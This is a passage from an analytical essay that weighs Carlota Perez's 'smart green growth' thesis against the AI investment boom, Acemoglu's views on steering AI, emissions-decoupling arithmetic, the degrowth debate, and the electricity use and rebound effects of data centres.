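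AI also has enough paying customers, which past busts lacked. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the centres committed for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year, to about 2.7 times its present level. However, the 143 per cent may overstate the industry's strength, because some of the revenue may last only as long as investment in AI companies does. Sharma, in the essay that Huxiu carries, describes technology giants investing in AI companies that then buy the giants' services.

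It is less clear that finance leads this boom as Perez's theory requires. The Irish Times put data-centre spending by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $750 billion for 2025 and 2026 together. In her theory, investment by established companies like these is a sign of the deployment period. But outside money, much of it debt, is now funding the construction, and Sharma expects leases and other hidden debts to add about $3 trillion over ten years. A speculative boom led by the largest producers does not fit easily into either of her two periods.

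The size of the boom makes it harder for governments to take charge. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that the United States could have wound down the Manhattan Project without causing a stock market crash. Van Nieuwerburgh puts AI spending at an average of 3.6 per cent of American GDP a year, and a government that depends on that much spending has a strong reason not to tax or slow it. Perez would answer that this is why large reforms have needed a crisis.

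### What direction, and whose

Perez says much more about why governments should direct AI than about how. In her 2024 essay, she calls for subsidies that move technology in a greener direction, regulation of industries and platforms that do known harm, and above all a financial system that serves the real economy. These measures are for ICT in general. She does not discuss who may build the most powerful AI systems, what data centres should pay for electricity or which uses of AI deserve public money. On AI specifically, she warns that it is unlikely to make the economy greener or fairer while financial markets remain unregulated.

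Her general measures would affect AI unevenly. A tax on energy and materials would raise the cost of data centres and reward companies that run them efficiently. But it would not distinguish between a system that designs batteries and one that looks for oil. It would also do little to protect the service jobs in her plan, because an AI tutor needs hardly any material and little electricity per lesson.

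Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, appeared with Perez in 2025 on *Steering the AI revolution*, a CEPS podcast episode about how institutions direct innovation and whether the way companies organise work should be a public concern. Both hold that technology leaves room for choice, and Perez cited *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu's book with Simon Johnson, when she made that point to Lebdioui.

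Acemoglu wants AI to create new tasks that complement human skills. In MIT's *AI is not improving productivity* (2026), a podcast interview, he warns that current incentives favour automation and centralisation, and he wants regulators to steer AI towards social good. He told Me, Myself, and AI that the leading corporations have little incentive to develop AI for particular fields because that is not their business model. According to MIT News, he says that under better policies AI could, for example, help workers communicate and let them control their own data.

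Acemoglu's aim and Perez's can conflict. Software that heats a building efficiently without a caretaker would suit Perez's aim better, while an assistant that made oil engineers more skilled would suit Acemoglu's. Perez relies on new jobs elsewhere in the economy to make up for automation, whereas Acemoglu would change the technology so that fewer jobs disappear. His approach is safer if AI can do much of the service work she is counting on, but it would be hard to write into law because the same program can help one junior lawyer and replace another.

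The European Union's AI plans in 2026 emphasise goals other than environmental ones, even though its Green Deal made greening an economic strategy. In November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, and needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty. Later that month the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030 and concentrating on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics.

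These plans involve large-scale public direction, but their main stated goals are capacity and competitiveness. Rules that made the new centres use less power would reduce the harm AI does, but wouldn't determine what people use it for. Perez argues mainly against leaving technology to the markets, and in Europe she has largely won that argument over AI. She would still have to persuade governments to put environmental goals ahead of the ones they have chosen.

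## Whether digital growth can be green

Smart green growth can work only if output keeps rising while environmental harm falls quickly. Perez thinks digital technology makes this possible because it is intangible and can turn products into services. She told Lebdioui that music, film and some books and newspapers have already made this change, but that the technologies themselves must also become greener.

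Economists call the separation of economic growth from environmental harm decoupling. It is relative when emissions or material use rise more slowly than output, and absolute when they fall while output rises. Global decoupling was only relative in 2025. According to GreenTech Lead's *Global CO2 Emissions Reach 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025 as Growth Slows*, global GDP grew by about 3.1 per cent, while energy-related carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.4 per cent to a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes. Warming depends on total emissions, so relative decoupling only makes the problem grow more slowly.

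### How fast emissions would have to fall

The arithmetic needs two numbers, the growth rate and the yearly fall in emissions per unit of output, or emissions intensity:

yearly change in emissions = (1 + growth) × (1 − fall in intensity) − 1

If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and emissions intensity falls by 5 per cent a year, emissions drop by 3.1 per cent a year and halve in about 22 years. To halve them in ten years with the same growth, intensity would have to fall by about 8.5 per cent a year. Without growth, it would still have to fall by 6.7 per cent a year, so growth adds about 1.8 percentage points to the required annual fall.

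The necessary speed depends on how much warming people are willing to accept. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, puts carbon dioxide emissions in 2026 at 43.3 billion tonnes, including those from deforestation, and gives the amount the world can still emit under each warming limit. The table shows the percentage by which emissions would have to fall every year from 2027 to stay within each limit, if that percentage stayed the same. The last column assumes that the world economy keeps growing at 3.1 per cent.

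| Warming limit | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Yearly fall in emissions | Yearly fall in intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 22% | 25% |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 7.8% | 10.6% |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 4.0% | 6.9% |

The intensity of energy-related emissions fell by about 2.6 per cent in 2025. To meet even the 2°C limit, it would have to fall more than two and a half times as fast every year for decades.

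### What countries have achieved

Some countries have done much better than the world as a whole. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), a report by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, covers 113 countries and finds absolute decoupling in 43 of them between 2015 and 2023, up from 32 in the decade before the Paris Agreement. It uses consumption-based emissions, which include the carbon released abroad to make a country's imports. Territorial figures count only emissions within a country's borders, so a country can improve them by closing factories and importing the same goods. Euronews (2025) lists Norway, Switzerland and the UK among the countries with the largest proportional cuts.

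The title of the think tank's press release, *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, sounds better than the result because the 92 per cent includes relative decoupling. Countries with absolute decoupling produce only 46 per cent of global GDP. CSIRO reports a stricter count, limited to economies with significant falls in fossil emissions. There were 40 in 2016–2025, up from 22 in the previous decade, and they produce 26 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. CSIRO does not specify whether the figures include imports.

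A country can join either list with slow cuts. In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) measured how fast emissions fell in 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019, again using consumption-based figures. Eleven countries met the criteria of continuous economic growth and a sustained fall in emissions. Their emissions fell by an average of 1.6 per cent a year, ranging from 0.8 to 4.0 per cent. Britain's emissions fell by 3.1 per cent a year and its intensity by 5.3 per cent, almost exactly as in the 22-year example above.

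Vogel and Hickel then gave each country a share of the remaining carbon budget in proportion to its population. To keep to their 1.5°C shares, the eleven countries would have had to cut emissions by an average of 30 per cent a year by 2025. That test is now close to meaningless because the 1.5°C budget will be gone in less than four years at current emissions, so the result for 1.7°C is more useful. On average the countries needed to cut emissions more than eight times as fast by 2025, but Britain needed only to double its rate by then and triple it by 2030. These targets are very demanding, but they are not absurd for the best performers.

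The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4 per cent fall in fossil CO2 emissions in 2026, partly because solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Oil emissions fell by 1.9 per cent, but this was probably a short-term response to the Iran conflict. Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that the International Energy Agency thinks emissions might have peaked in 2025 but still expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

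### Materials and intangible consumption

Carbon is probably an easier problem than material use, because clean energy can replace fossil fuels. *Is Decoupling GDP Growth from Environmental Impact Possible?* (2016) gives two older examples of substances that industry replaced, lead in petrol and ozone-destroying gases in refrigerators. Materials as a whole have no substitute. A manufacturer can replace the steel in a refrigerator with aluminium, but still has to make it out of some material.

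The record on materials is worse. *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth*, a 2020 review, found ample evidence that sustained absolute decoupling from resource use had not occurred, although relative decoupling was common. Vogel and Hickel see little evidence that rich countries are reducing their material footprints fast enough. Perez acknowledges that every wind turbine and solar panel needs an enormous amount of material. But coal power also depends on mining, and a coal plant needs new fuel every day, whereas a solar panel needs its materials once and recyclers can recover some of them. Durable, rented appliances would also reduce the need for new materials.

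Emissions can still rise when all growth comes from intangible consumption. Suppose, for illustration, that people spend 40 per cent of their money on goods and 60 per cent on services, and that a euro spent on goods causes four times the emissions of a euro spent on services. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year for ten years and all the extra money goes to services, output rises by 22 per cent and emissions rise by 10 per cent, a pattern known as relative decoupling. Emissions would fall only if people bought fewer goods or if production became cleaner. Even if people bought only services by the tenth year, emissions would be only about 45 per cent lower than at the start, because schools, clinics and concert halls need energy too.

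New pastimes can also add to old ones. A family that takes up music lessons may keep buying clothes and flying on holiday, so Perez's good life has to at least partly replace the old one.

### The degrowth case and Perez's reply

Vogel and Hickel conclude that rich countries should stop pursuing growth. They propose cutting energy-intensive and less necessary consumption, such as private jets, SUVs, air travel and industrial meat. With lower energy demand, countries would need to build fewer wind farms and power lines, and the workers and factories freed up could speed up the rest of the transition. A job guarantee, shorter working hours and a minimum income would protect people if GDP fell. Parrique, an economist who also supports degrowth, thinks there is "mass hysteria" about decoupling.

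The arithmetic supports the case against growth less than its advocates might expect. If emissions must fall by 30 per cent a year, 2 per cent growth raises the required annual fall in emissions per unit of GDP only from 30 to about 31.4 per cent. Vogel and Hickel would object to this calculation. They say that lowering GDP in a model while keeping the same rate of decoupling misrepresents their proposal, because cutting the most polluting consumption also lowers emissions per unit of GDP. This is a good reply, but it makes what people stop buying more important than whether total output grows. They also concede that existing scenarios of this kind for Britain, France and Germany still fall short of the countries' fair shares.

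Another objection concerns the purpose of growth, since Perez wants technology to improve people's lives and treats higher output only as a means to that. The economist Amartya Sen judges development by the freedoms people have, and Kate Raworth's "doughnut" combines a minimum standard of living with an ecological ceiling. A government with such aims could use all the digital technology in Perez's plan whether or not the economy grew. It would also have to count the mines, factories and waste behind the devices, which are easy to overlook when the product is a film on a screen.

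Perez shares the motives of degrowth scholars but finds their proposals insufficient. She told Lebdioui that they often extrapolate from the age of mass production to argue that growth cannot be green. She cites Freeman, who responded to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on resource depletion, by arguing that the nature of growth and who benefits from it matter, rather than its speed.

This part of her reply does address the physical objection. Extrapolation is a weakness in studies that use long histories. For example, *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* (Freire-González, Padilla Rosa and Raymond, 2024) covers periods from 1822 to 2018 and finds that the link between income and emissions per person was weakening but still positive worldwide. That criticism doesn't apply to Vogel and Hickel, whose data begin in 2013, more than forty years after the microprocessor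 was introduced. Perez could correctly reply that governments had not yet given the information revolution a direction in those years, but she would still have no example of a country that has grown and cut emissions fast enough. Similarly, her point about the nature of growth explains why intensity can fall, but not why it would fall by 7 or 10 per cent a year.

The rest of her reply is political. She says degrowth scholars have no plan for convincing the majority, and that their programme might require a revolution and an autocratic government to decide which industries disappear. She adds that people will not be won over by being asked to give up a car, which may be their only asset and their only way to get to work. She is probably right that degrowth would lose most elections. But its unpopularity does not show that green growth is fast enough, and both programmes could fail.

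The two sides support many of the same policies, including insulation, repair, durable products, better public transport and a guaranteed income, and both want poorer countries to develop. If these measures cut emissions too slowly, Vogel and Hickel would restrict flying and large cars even if output fell, while Perez would look for a more attractive alternative. Because so little of the carbon budget is left, a government following Perez would need to decide in advance how long to wait for such an alternative.

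### AI's use of electricity

AI is a good test of the claim that digital technology is intangible. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world total. A year earlier, IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 for 2030. Consumption grew by 17 per cent in 2025, and by 50 per cent in data centres built mainly for AI. Shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment make much faster growth unlikely before 2030, but the IEA thinks demand could exceed its projections after that.

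This happened while the energy needed for a given AI task was falling at least tenfold a year. If AI data centres used 50 per cent more electricity over a year, they must have done something like fifteen times as much work, measured in tasks of a fixed kind. Simple questions are not the main cause of the growth in electricity use. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a short AI text would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. Generating video, reasoning at length or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

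Renewables and natural gas will probably supply most of the added power, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*. Some American developers are planning on-site gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. To keep the supply reliable, developers have to build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre needs. Once they have paid for these plants, they will have a reason to keep running them.

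The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data-centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. This is less than 1 per cent of the world's current carbon dioxide emissions, so AI's electricity use alone will not determine whether growth can be green. It matters more in some countries. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* lists data centres among the reasons American energy demand grew unusually fast in 2025.

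### Possible savings and the rebound effect

AI can also save energy, for example by adjusting industrial processes or getting more out of existing power lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, if companies and governments remove the barriers to adoption. If the saved energy were as carbon-intensive as today's average, this would cut emissions by roughly 1.2 billion tonnes (3 per cent of 38.4 billion), more than three times the projected emissions of data centres. This emissions estimate is probably too high because energy should be cleaner by 2035.

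Subtracting one figure from the other would not show that AI is green. Data centres already use their electricity, and meters can record it. The savings are an estimate that assumes energy companies have enough digital skills, share their data and replace old equipment, and nobody can meter the energy that a factory would have used without AI. The 13 exajoules cover all fuels, whereas the 950 terawatt-hours cover only electricity and leave out the heat lost in generating it. The two figures also largely concern different software. A program that controls a furnace may need very little computing, so its savings do not depend on building data centres for video generation.

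Rebound effects can shrink the savings further. Suppose software cuts the fuel for each lorry journey by 10 per cent, and hauliers respond to the lower cost by making 5 per cent more journeys. Fuel use falls by only 5.5 per cent, so the rebound cancels 45 per cent of the saving. The rapid growth of AI is not all rebound, because people would have used much more AI as it became more capable even if each task had still needed the same amount of energy.

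The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent. That could cancel anywhere from a third of the possible 3 per cent saving to more than all of it, although the two estimates rest on different assumptions. The increase is fairly small because the IEA expects most of the growth to come from knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where extra output needs less energy. That supports Perez's view of intangible growth. But the estimate is based on task-by-task productivity gains, and AI that speeds up research could raise growth by much more. If growth doubled from 2 to 4 per cent a year, halving emissions in ten years would require emissions intensity to fall by 10.3 per cent a year instead of 8.5. Faster research could also speed up improvements in clean technology, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

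The IEA thinks energy policy and energy technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will. Perez's proposed tax on energy and materials is well suited to the rebound problem. When software makes a lorry journey cheaper, a higher fuel tax can offset the saving, so hauliers have no financial reason to make more journeys. Without such a policy, people and businesses will spend part of the money AI saves them on more consumption.
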